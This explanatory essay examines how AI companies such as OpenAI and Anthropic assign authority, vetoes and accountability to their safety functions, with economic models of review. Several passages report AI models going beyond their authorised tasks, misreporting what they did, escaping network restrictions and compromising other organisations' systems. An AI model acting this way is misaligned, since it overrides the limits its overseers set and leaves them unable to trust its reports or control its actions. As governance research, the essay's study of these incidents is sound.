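# How AI companies organise safety and risk functions: authority, accountability and incentives

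## What a risk function is and what it can be allowed to decide

A risk function is the group of staff whose job is to assess and challenge the risks their colleagues take. In companies that build advanced AI, it is usually called something like safety, preparedness or responsible AI. Its members judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release to the public. Some of these groups can only advise, while others can stop the work. Much of what outsiders know about their powers comes from frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

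OpenAI had to make such a judgement in September 2026, when it was planning to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The Free Press Journal reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. OpenAI shelved the release a day before its annual developer conference. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems.

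Neither account names the person who made the decision, and nothing in them suggests a dispute. Suppose there had been a dispute over a model that was ready for release, with customers waiting and each week of delay costing revenue. The head of product wants to release it, but the head of safety has read the same test results and is not satisfied. Whoever decides could make a wrongful release, letting out a model the company should have stopped, or a wrongful hold, stopping one it should have released. Who decides, and who answers for each mistake, depends on how the company has organised its risk function.

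### The three lines

Most of the vocabulary for such arrangements comes from the three lines of defence model. The Institute of Internal Auditors maintains the model, and banks in particular have adopted it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes what it would look like in an AI company.

The first line is the research and product teams. They build the model, so they have primary responsibility for managing its risks. That responsibility runs from the research lead or product manager up to an executive such as the chief technology officer, and Schuett advises against splitting it between executives, because that dilutes it. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who supply expertise that the builders lack and also monitor and challenge how the builders handle risk. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two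 and reports to the board of directors, independently of management. The division is meant to close gaps, which appear when nobody is responsible for a risk or when two teams each assume that the other is.

Safety teams fit this scheme awkwardly. Schuett's sample organisation chart puts a head of alignment (research into making AI systems behave as people intend) among the research teams, in the first line. He also advises companies not to give second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which in his view rarely see risk management as their job. He was writing in 2023, when he described mid-sized laboratories as lacking a dedicated risk team, with OpenAI's new Preparedness team as a notable exception. It seems better to classify safety staff by their task than by their team's name. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing first-line work, while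 a colleague who tests whether the training succeeded, and tells management when it did not, is doing second-line work and belongs to the risk function. If one team does both, it is checking its own work.

Schuett counts a legal team as second line only if it has no power to make decisions; once it is responsible for ensuring compliance, it belongs to the first line. By the same reasoning, a safety team with a veto would take on part of the first line's role and some responsibility for whatever it lets through. A company may want its risk staff to be both detached and able to make decisions, but the model separates these roles.

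The model is widely used, but that is weak evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed it, though the survey left out respondents who had never heard of it. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% among financial institutions. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and critics doubt that second-line staff are independent enough to challenge anyone. It is safer to treat the model as a description of roles than as a way to reduce risk.

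### A ladder of powers

The three lines model defines who should challenge whom, but not what happens when a challenge fails to persuade. That depends on the powers the risk function holds, which range from very weak to very strong. Several of the examples below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety framework. Under it, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each covered model. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

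1. To be informed. The holder learns what the evidence is and can do nothing further with it. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.
2. To advise. The Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs before deployment, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.
3. To require a written answer. Managers may proceed against a warning, but only after they have put their reasons on record. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a record of this kind for every consequential decision at an AI company, with the name of whoever overrode the warning.
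4. To approve. A piece of work needs the function's consent before it can take effect. The Safety Advisory Group approves OpenAI's threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm.
5. To veto, subject to override. The function can stop a decision that others favour, and a higher authority can reverse the stop. The president of the United States can veto a bill, and two thirds of both houses of Congress can pass it anyway.
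6. To veto finally. Nobody in the organisation can reverse the stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

A veto is the power to stop a decision that others favour, whether or not someone more senior can reverse the stop. The risk function's level of authority determines who has to persuade whom when it disagrees with managers. A function that only advises has to persuade the managers, but if its approval is required, the managers have to persuade it or appeal to someone more senior. A right to approve something therefore includes a veto over it, and a company that grants this right should also specify whether anyone can override a refusal. Otherwise, the company will have to settle that question during the first serious dispute, probably under deadline.

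One group can hold different powers over different matters. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only recommends whether a model should be released, but it has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This second power may matter more than the right to advise, since a model outside the framework never reaches the review.

### Formal and real authority

Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a person who can only warn, audit, publish or recommend does not have control, because control requires the ability to prevent or interrupt an action while that can still change the outcome. This seems correct as a statement about rights, but it leaves out much of how companies actually run. Economists describe what is missing by distinguishing formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual influence over the decision.

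Formal authority and real authority can belong to different people. An executive with no time to study the test results may sign whatever the safety advisers recommend, so the advisers hold most of the real authority without any right to decide. A team may also have a written veto but little real authority, because it hears of a launch on the morning it happens and knows that its members' promotions depend on the people who want to launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a cord on a Toyota assembly line that any worker can pull to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for pulling it. Few workers would pull it if they could be punished.

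To tell which kind of authority a risk function has, an outsider could look at how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop became necessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this the most informative figure. They regard a stop that nobody has ever used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", but they do not want companies to score themselves by the number of stops. Counting changed decisions is better than counting stops but still imperfect, because a company could include trivial amendments, and the most influential risk staff may settle matters in conversation before there is any formal challenge.

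### Accountability

Authority concerns who makes a decision, while accountability concerns what happens to the decision-maker afterwards. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum does not have to impose consequences every time, but they must be possible, which distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information.

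Bovens wrote about European Union institutions, but his definition does not depend on that setting, and it excludes several things that AI companies might call accountability. Publishing a model's test results is transparency, and it becomes accountability only when a particular forum can question the company about the results and act on the answers. Keeping a record of who approved what is also not enough by itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the name "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

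An outside forum may exist for wrongful release. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court can demand explanations and impose penalties. It is hard to think of an equivalent for wrongful hold. Whoever stops a harmless model for two months will answer, if at all, to a chief executive or a board.

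In Bovens's scheme, a risk function with a veto is both a forum and an actor. As a forum, it hears managers explain why they want to proceed, questions them, and can block the decision, which is one of the possible consequences Bovens lists. As an actor, it needs to answer to another forum for its own approvals and refusals. If nobody could question a final veto afterwards, the people holding it would have power without accountability, however well they used it.

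### Three gates

A gate is a point where work needs approval to proceed. AI development has three obvious places for one: before a training run starts or continues, before staff use the model internally, and before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 policy statement, divides development in nearly the same way, into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

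Release is the checkpoint that outsiders see, and companies may set their strictest standard there. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes a statement Jain gave CNBC about GPT-6.1 Astra. She said OpenAI wants development to be safe wherever it happens but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. A checkpoint at release also has the advantage that there is a finished model to test, whereas before training there are only forecasts.

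A check only at release still comes late, first because it can't catch harm a model does before then. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

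Using a model internally also carries risks. OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November statement. A company that withholds a model from the public still has to decide whether employees should work with it every day.

The other reason is that earlier decisions constrain the decision to release. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and say that earlier ones can make it inevitable, such as which training environments the company filtered, which evaluations it ran and which incidents it classed as minor. By the time the model is ready, the company has spent the money and perhaps told customers a date. A risk function that first gets involved at this point can still say no, but other people have already narrowed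 its options, and refusing now disrupts the company's plans most.

OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the highest capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Earlier that month, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration flaw to reach the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. That halt was a response to an incident, whereas the proposed documentation would be required before training could continue. OpenAI has also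 built a system that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone still needs the authority to give that order and the information to know when to give it.

### The design problem

Stops of this kind are expensive. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The people responsible for revenue, schedules and research progress bear the losses, while a risk function that can stop work usually does not. A lost quarter does not count against the head of safety as it does against the head of product.

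The managers on the other side bear the consequences of delay but only part of the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No manager could compensate for a loss on that scale, and most of it would fall on people outside the company. Even in the much smaller Hugging Face incident, another firm's systems were among those compromised.

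Each side fully sees a downside that the other sees only in part, and both may be sincere. Moving the veto from one side to the other changes which downside gets too little weight. A chief executive above both sides can weigh the two more evenly, but will usually know less about the evidence than either side.

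## Who recommends, decides and overrules in AI companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to release a model and which remaining risks the company accepts. Others supply evidence and advice beforehand or review the decision afterwards.

### From test results to a release at OpenAI

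The process starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that suggests a model may have reached one of two dangerous levels of capability, High or Critical. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk, for example by helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level would create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. The test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group.

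The group does not have to follow the scores mechanically. It can consider doubts about a test and ask for slower, deeper studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also considers a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could happen, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the group's instructions already include a caution against wrongly holding back a release.

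The framework does not name the team that runs the tests or writes the two reports. The group mostly judges evidence that others have selected and summarised, so it depends heavily on that team. It may ask independent experts for a second opinion but does not have to.

Besides rejecting the group's advice, leadership can decide without it, because OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging its deliberations. Such a rule is reasonable, because a committee that can withhold its advice indefinitely has a veto in practice and never has to defend a refusal. But the rule is broader than this problem requires. A deadline would also have prevented endless delay, while still requiring the chief executive to hear the group's advice before deciding.

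Leadership also appoints the group's chair, who settles disagreements within the group, and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms. A chief executive who dislikes the group's advice can therefore overrule it at once and replace its members within a year.

The board is above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can review decisions and demand reports. The framework does not limit reversals to stopping a release, so the board could also order the release of a model that the chief executive had held back. The framework also does not require leadership to wait for the committee before releasing a model. If the board later reverses a release, the company can withdraw the model but cannot undo what people have already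 done with it.

| Step at OpenAI | Who acts | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and write the reports | Staff whom the framework does not name | The Safety Advisory Group, by asking for more evidence |
| Judge the model's capabilities and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group, with its chair settling disagreements | The chief executive or a designee |
| Decide on release | The chief executive or a designee | The board |
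| Review the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board |
| Change the framework | The chief executive or a designee, after a recommendation from the group | The board |

Suppose the head of safety in the earlier example worked at OpenAI and had convinced the Safety Advisory Group that the safeguards were too weak. The head of product could take the case to the chief executive, who could release the model anyway. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model at the High level, but leadership has the final judgement on what is sufficient. The release would therefore seem to comply with the framework without a waiver. Employees may report suspected violations and raise concerns about how the company applies the framework, but an overruled adviser would struggle to identify a broken rule and would depend on the board choosing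 to look into the decision.

Outsiders might not learn when the chief executive goes against the group's recommendation. OpenAI undertakes to record the group's reasoning internally and, for major releases, to publish its own reasons for deploying the model, but it does not expressly promise to tell the public about such a disagreement. Employees are better able to find out because they can ask for a summary of the recommendation.

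### Who can change OpenAI's rules

The last row of the table matters because the person who applies the rules can also change them, subject only to the board. One provision already allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards without rewriting the framework if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

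The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has been planning to replace it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. In September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the framework's thresholds and judged that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI sets that standard, so its leadership controls both the halt and the condition for ending it.

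In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it intends to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The risks it covers include incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses, far below the level of harm that the Preparedness Framework covers. A model could therefore raise a legal concern without raising one under OpenAI's own policy.

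The legal document adds one overseer, the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the European Union. The board oversees the models' risks for EU purposes, but the document does not mention any power to stop a release. For further detail on who decides, it refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework. The document also states that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not specify who approves it.

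In its policy statement of November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This sounds weaker than the 2025 framework, which makes the group responsible for assessing every deployment the framework covers. It seems more likely that the statement also covers the much larger number of decisions made during training and internal use, many of which never had to go to the group, than that OpenAI has loosened the rule, because the sentence refers to determinations at every stage. Even so, the statement does not identify who makes a determination that the group never sees.

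### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026, a dispute arose over the staff who prepare the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the newspaper's account for the technology outlet TNW, says that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

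OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW on 18 August. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that neither side disputed the division of work by subject.

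Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether several subject leaders under one executive still count as a team. Whether somebody combines their findings into a single judgement matters more for a release decision. Constantin argued in the article that no single team still had the whole picture.

Some risks cross subject boundaries. OpenAI warns in its 2025 framework that a model with strong hacking skills might also be able to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. Such a model could get around the systems that contain and monitor it, which would weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist looking only at hacking skills could miss this. Either Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, could bring the findings together. If Jain does, OpenAI still has someone with an overall view, but the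 group may depend on one executive's account of the evidence. If her staff also build the safeguards, they would be assessing their own work.

It is also unclear what became of the team's leader. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported in February 2026 that Scandinaro had become Head of Preparedness. In May, OpenAI listed that post separately from the Head of Safety Systems and allowed the holder of either post to propose changes to its legal framework. In August, the spokesperson mentioned only Jain. This omission doesn't show that OpenAI abolished the post, but it leaves open who would present the evidence on a disputed model.

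### Anthropic's officer and trust

In the 2025 version of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to maintaining the post of Responsible Scaling Officer as one of several measures for putting the policy into effect. The company published a rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in February 2026 and amended it again in April.

A Responsible Scaling Officer may belong to the first or second line, depending on what the officer signs and what other job they hold. An officer who only advises is second line, but one who must sign off a release takes on part of the first line's role. A second job running research or product development would blur the roles further, because the officer would benefit from the releases they challenge. But a senior researcher would understand the test results and would be hard to exclude from important meetings. Such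 an officer might therefore have more real authority than a detached specialist, but would be less independent.

Much of Anthropic's published evidence appears in its Risk Reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, and includes unreleased models. It has a section on the review done before a model is used internally, and it includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review might catch errors that staff missed, but it is not independent, because Anthropic built Claude.

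Another body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, helps decide who supervises the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, it also advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risks. Under version 3.2 of the policy, adopted on 29 April 2026, the trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, and receives regular briefings.

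Anthropic's trust could not stop a release directly, and its strongest power is over the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the arrangement in the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. The trust can elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats, but it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. If the trust objected to a release, it could advise against it and ask for an outside review. If that failed, it could replace directors and hope that the new board intervened.

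That last step is a slow way to settle a dispute over a model due for release next week. OpenAI's board formally has the power to reverse the decision itself, which should be faster. The trust may still influence decisions without replacing anyone, because directors know that it can remove them. How much influence this gives the trust depends on whether they expect it to act, which an outsider cannot learn from the rules alone.

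Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes the critic Nathan Calvin's claim that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the limits on internal use have to come from the Responsible Scaling Policy and the review described in the Risk Report, so it would be particularly important to know who conducts that review and whether they can refuse permission.

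### What the other companies put in writing

Outsiders can trace even less of the decision process at most other companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pauses in development. It was also unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

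The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. Governance includes decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

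Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies for each criterion. Each of these practices exists in at least one published framework, which makes it harder to argue that they are unworkable.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the combined best practice scored 75%. In risk analysis, the figures were 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance arrangements from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks do not exist yet. This seems right, because a company can write down who can overrule the head of safety without any scientific advance.

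One criterion asked whether a company had an executive dedicated to risk. The median score was 0%. Anthropic received 75% because it described a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a technology group based in the United Arab Emirates, each received 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it fully. Microsoft's and G42's frameworks gave little information about what the person in that role could do. Stelling and colleagues name no comparable role at the other eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal audit.

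Companies may have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise never to release a model without the risk officer's consent gives the state much more to enforce than a promise to consult the officer "as appropriate". A law meant to make companies keep their commitments could therefore encourage them to make weaker ones, unless it also specifies what a framework must contain.

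The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involved judgement. A document can omit part of an organisation. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, does not mention a Head of Preparedness, although the company recruited one the following February. A company could also earn a high score for a risk officer whom its executives routinely ignore.

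The benchmark is also open to question because it assumes that practices from older industries suit AI companies. A company loses marks for leaving out internal audit, although the benefits of the three lines model, which includes internal audit, remain unproven. A low score is good evidence that a company has not told outsiders how it makes decisions, but weaker evidence that it makes them badly.

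Some of the frameworks have also changed since the study came out in December 2025. OpenAI has added its legal framework, and Anthropic's score of 75% for its risk officer was based on a policy it has since replaced.

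## What a veto does to decisions

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise against a release but cannot stop one. Critics objected to this arrangement as soon as the company published the first version of its framework, in December 2023. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the company's leadership and the board each to have a veto over any risky deployment.

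An extra veto stops some dangerous releases but also some safe ones. How many of each depends on how often the reviewers are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same models. Even before anyone uses it, a veto can change what people propose and perhaps who is chosen to hold it.

### Counting the mistakes

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme ways for organisations to combine the judgements of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs every reviewer's approval, so each reviewer has a veto. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a team that fails to convince one reviewer can try another.

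If n reviewers judge independently, and each passes a certain kind of project with probability p, a hierarchy, where every reviewer must approve, passes it with probability p^n. A polyarchy, where one approval is enough, passes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Adding reviewers lowers the first probability and raises the second. A hierarchy therefore makes fewer wrongful releases than a polyarchy but more wrongful holds.

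A hypothetical company considers 100 releases, 5 of which are dangerous. Each reviewer passes 90% of the safe releases and 20% of the dangerous ones. These rates are invented, but they show how quickly the two kinds of mistake, blocking safe releases and passing dangerous ones, trade off.

| Arrangement | Safe releases passed, out of 95 | Dangerous releases passed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 85.5 | 1 |
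| Two reviewers, each with a veto | 76.95 | 0.2 |
| Three reviewers, each with a veto | 69.26 | 0.04 |
| Two reviewers, either of whom can approve | 94.05 | 1.8 |
| Three reviewers, deciding by majority | 92.34 | 0.52 |

The second veto stops another 0.8 dangerous releases and holds back another 8.55 safe ones. Leaving aside the resources the review uses, it is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is more than about 10.7 times as bad as a wrongful hold (8.55 divided by 0.8). Below that ratio, the company would do better to let either reviewer approve a release alone, which allows 8.55 more safe releases and 0.8 more dangerous ones than a single reviewer would.

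Each further veto is harder to justify, because fewer dangerous releases remain for it to catch. The third is justified only above a ratio of about 48, and the fourth only above 216. The required ratio also depends on how many proposals are dangerous. For the second veto, it would be about 56 if 1 in 100 proposals were dangerous, but only 2.25 if 20 in 100 were.

Most real committees fall between the two extremes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) went on to ask how much agreement a committee should require. In the example, a majority vote of three reviewers makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, though the company has to pay for three reviews. Replacing that majority with two vetoes would again be worthwhile only above a ratio of about 48.

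Mowshowitz's four vetoes would hold back about a third of the safe releases at these rates. But he expected the four bodies to defer to the leadership on reasonable decisions and sometimes to disagree without vetoing. If each passed 98% of safe releases and 50% of dangerous ones, the four together would pass 87.6 safe releases and 0.31 dangerous ones, which is better than the single strict reviewer on both counts. A company that adds vetoes should therefore also decide how serious an objection must be to justify one, although reviewers may apply a different standard if one kind of mistake harms them personally.

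For the harms that OpenAI's framework covers, even the higher ratios look easy to reach. If a wrongful hold cost $100 million and a wrongful release $200 billion, the ratio would be 2,000, and the same calculation would justify five vetoes in a row. The company would hold back about 39 of its 95 safe releases and let through one dangerous release in every 62,500 proposals. No real review process is likely to be that reliable. The calculation overstates reliability because it assumes that each reviewer has an independent chance of catching what the others missed.

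### Reviewers who share their evidence

At OpenAI, the advisory group and the chief executive largely depend on reports from the same staff. If a report leaves out a danger, both are likely to miss it.

Suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from gaps in a shared report and the other half from independent slips. Each reviewer still passes 20% of the dangerous models, but two vetoes now let through 0.56 of the five on average, instead of 0.2. If the reviewers' mistakes about safe models remain independent, the second veto still holds back 8.55 safe releases, so it is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 19 times as harmful as holding back a safe one. Adding more reviewers cannot reduce dangerous releases below 0.5, because none of them can see what the report omits.

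Sah (1991) draws a comparison with machines that engineers build from unreliable parts. A theorem by Moore and Shannon shows that a system of such parts can be completely reliable, but only if it has infinitely many of them, which to an economist means an infinite cost. For an AI company, a second source of evidence may be more useful than a third person's approval based on the first source.

Even so, a second reviewer can help without any new evidence. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examined 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers had incentives to lend as much as possible and could approve most applications alone. If the applicant's credit rating was too poor, or the loan too large relative to the value of the home, a risk manager on a fixed salary also had to agree. Berg compared similar loans on either side of these limits.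 The bank tightened the limits in May 2009, so Berg could also compare the same kinds of loan before and after the change.

He found that the risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half. In one group of borrowers with similar ratings, 5.26% defaulted on loans smaller than the home's value, which loan officers could approve alone. Only 1.77% defaulted on loans larger than the home's value, which look riskier but needed a risk manager's consent.

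The risk managers never spoke to borrowers and worked from documents sent by the loan officers. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, but nobody had budgeted for the work. The loan officer had an incentive to overlook this, while the risk manager, who read the same file, had an incentive to notice it. A second reviewer with different incentives can therefore correct a biased reading of the evidence, but cannot fill gaps in that evidence.

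The bank's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many sound applicants the veto turned away. Risk managers refused about a fifth of the applications they saw, and 3.18% of the loans that went ahead after their review defaulted within two years. If the default rate would otherwise have been about twice as high, and refusals alone brought it down, then roughly one in five of the refused applicants would have defaulted and the other four would have kept up their payments. A veto can therefore be wrong most of the times someone uses it and still halve the default rate. In the AI example, more than nine in ten of the second reviewer's refusals are wrongful holds.

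### Who knows enough to refuse

The risk managers in Berg's study could check an income statement or a house valuation. A safety team may find it harder to check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because the result depends on how well the testers tried to bring it out. If the research team did the testing, it will usually know more than the people with the veto.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this kind of dependence. In their model, a boss has the right to decide, and a subordinate looks into possible projects and recommends one. Their preferences only partly overlap. Each can work to learn what the projects are worth, and the boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks the project she likes best. An uninformed boss follows the subordinate's recommendation because a project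 she chose herself might be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

The more likely the boss is to know enough to overrule her subordinate, the less he gains from investigating. If he gains b when she adopts his preferred project, the extra benefit he gets from becoming informed is (1 − E)b, where E is the probability that she knows enough to overrule him. If she gave up the right to overrule him, this benefit would rise to (1 − βE)b, where β is the share of b that he could expect from her favourite project. With E at 0.5 and β at 0.6, the benefit is 0.5b when she can overrule him and 0.7b when she cannot. Giving up the right makes him work harder, but she loses control over the choice.

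A chief executive and an advisory safety team fit this model fairly well. An executive who frequently overrules the team gives it less reason to spend weeks on a difficult study whose findings may change nothing. The model is theoretical, though, and safety staff may investigate thoroughly out of conscience even when they expect to be overruled.

A veto over the research team gives the safety team a boss's right to refuse, but the researchers have chosen the tests, seen the failed runs and written the summary. If the safety team cannot judge the evidence for itself, it may approve whatever the researchers recommend, which leaves the real authority with them.

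A safety team could avoid this outcome by vetoing a release until the researchers show that it is not dangerous. In the basic model, the boss follows the subordinate's recommendation because even a project she dislikes is no worse for her than doing nothing. A dangerous release, however, is much worse than no release. Aghion and Tirole note that when one of the options would harm her, a boss who knows little can still use her authority to make the subordinate disclose information, by approving his proposal only once he has shown that it is not the harmful one.

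The method depends on what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the recipient can verify. This would include complete test logs, or enough access for the safety team to repeat an experiment, but not a researcher's assurance that the model seemed fine. The person with the veto needs enough expertise to recognise a proof, but doesn't necessarily need to be able to produce one.

A veto may also lead the researchers to tell the safety team less. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his boss's aims shares less of what he knows when she has the right to decide, because she could use it to overrule him. If their aims are close enough, he may share more. A safety team that wins a veto after a bitter dispute could therefore learn less than it did as an adviser. Having its own testers and direct access to the AI system would reduce this problem, but the researchers might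 then leave the search for dangers to the safety team.

Reviewers rely more on the people proposing a project when time is short. Aghion and Tirole find that the boss investigates less, and is more likely to approve without checking, when a product will soon be obsolete. They also suggest, without modelling it formally, that a subordinate with an unwelcome project might gain by submitting it late, although the boss might take the delay as a warning. An AI company could make late submission less tempting by setting a minimum review period that starts only when the evidence is complete.

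### How a veto works when nobody uses it

People who expect a review usually prepare for it. If a product team knows that a safety reviewer will refuse a model with weak safeguards, it can strengthen the safeguards months before the review, plan a narrower release or drop the project. The reviewer then approves whatever is submitted, and an outsider might think the veto had no effect.

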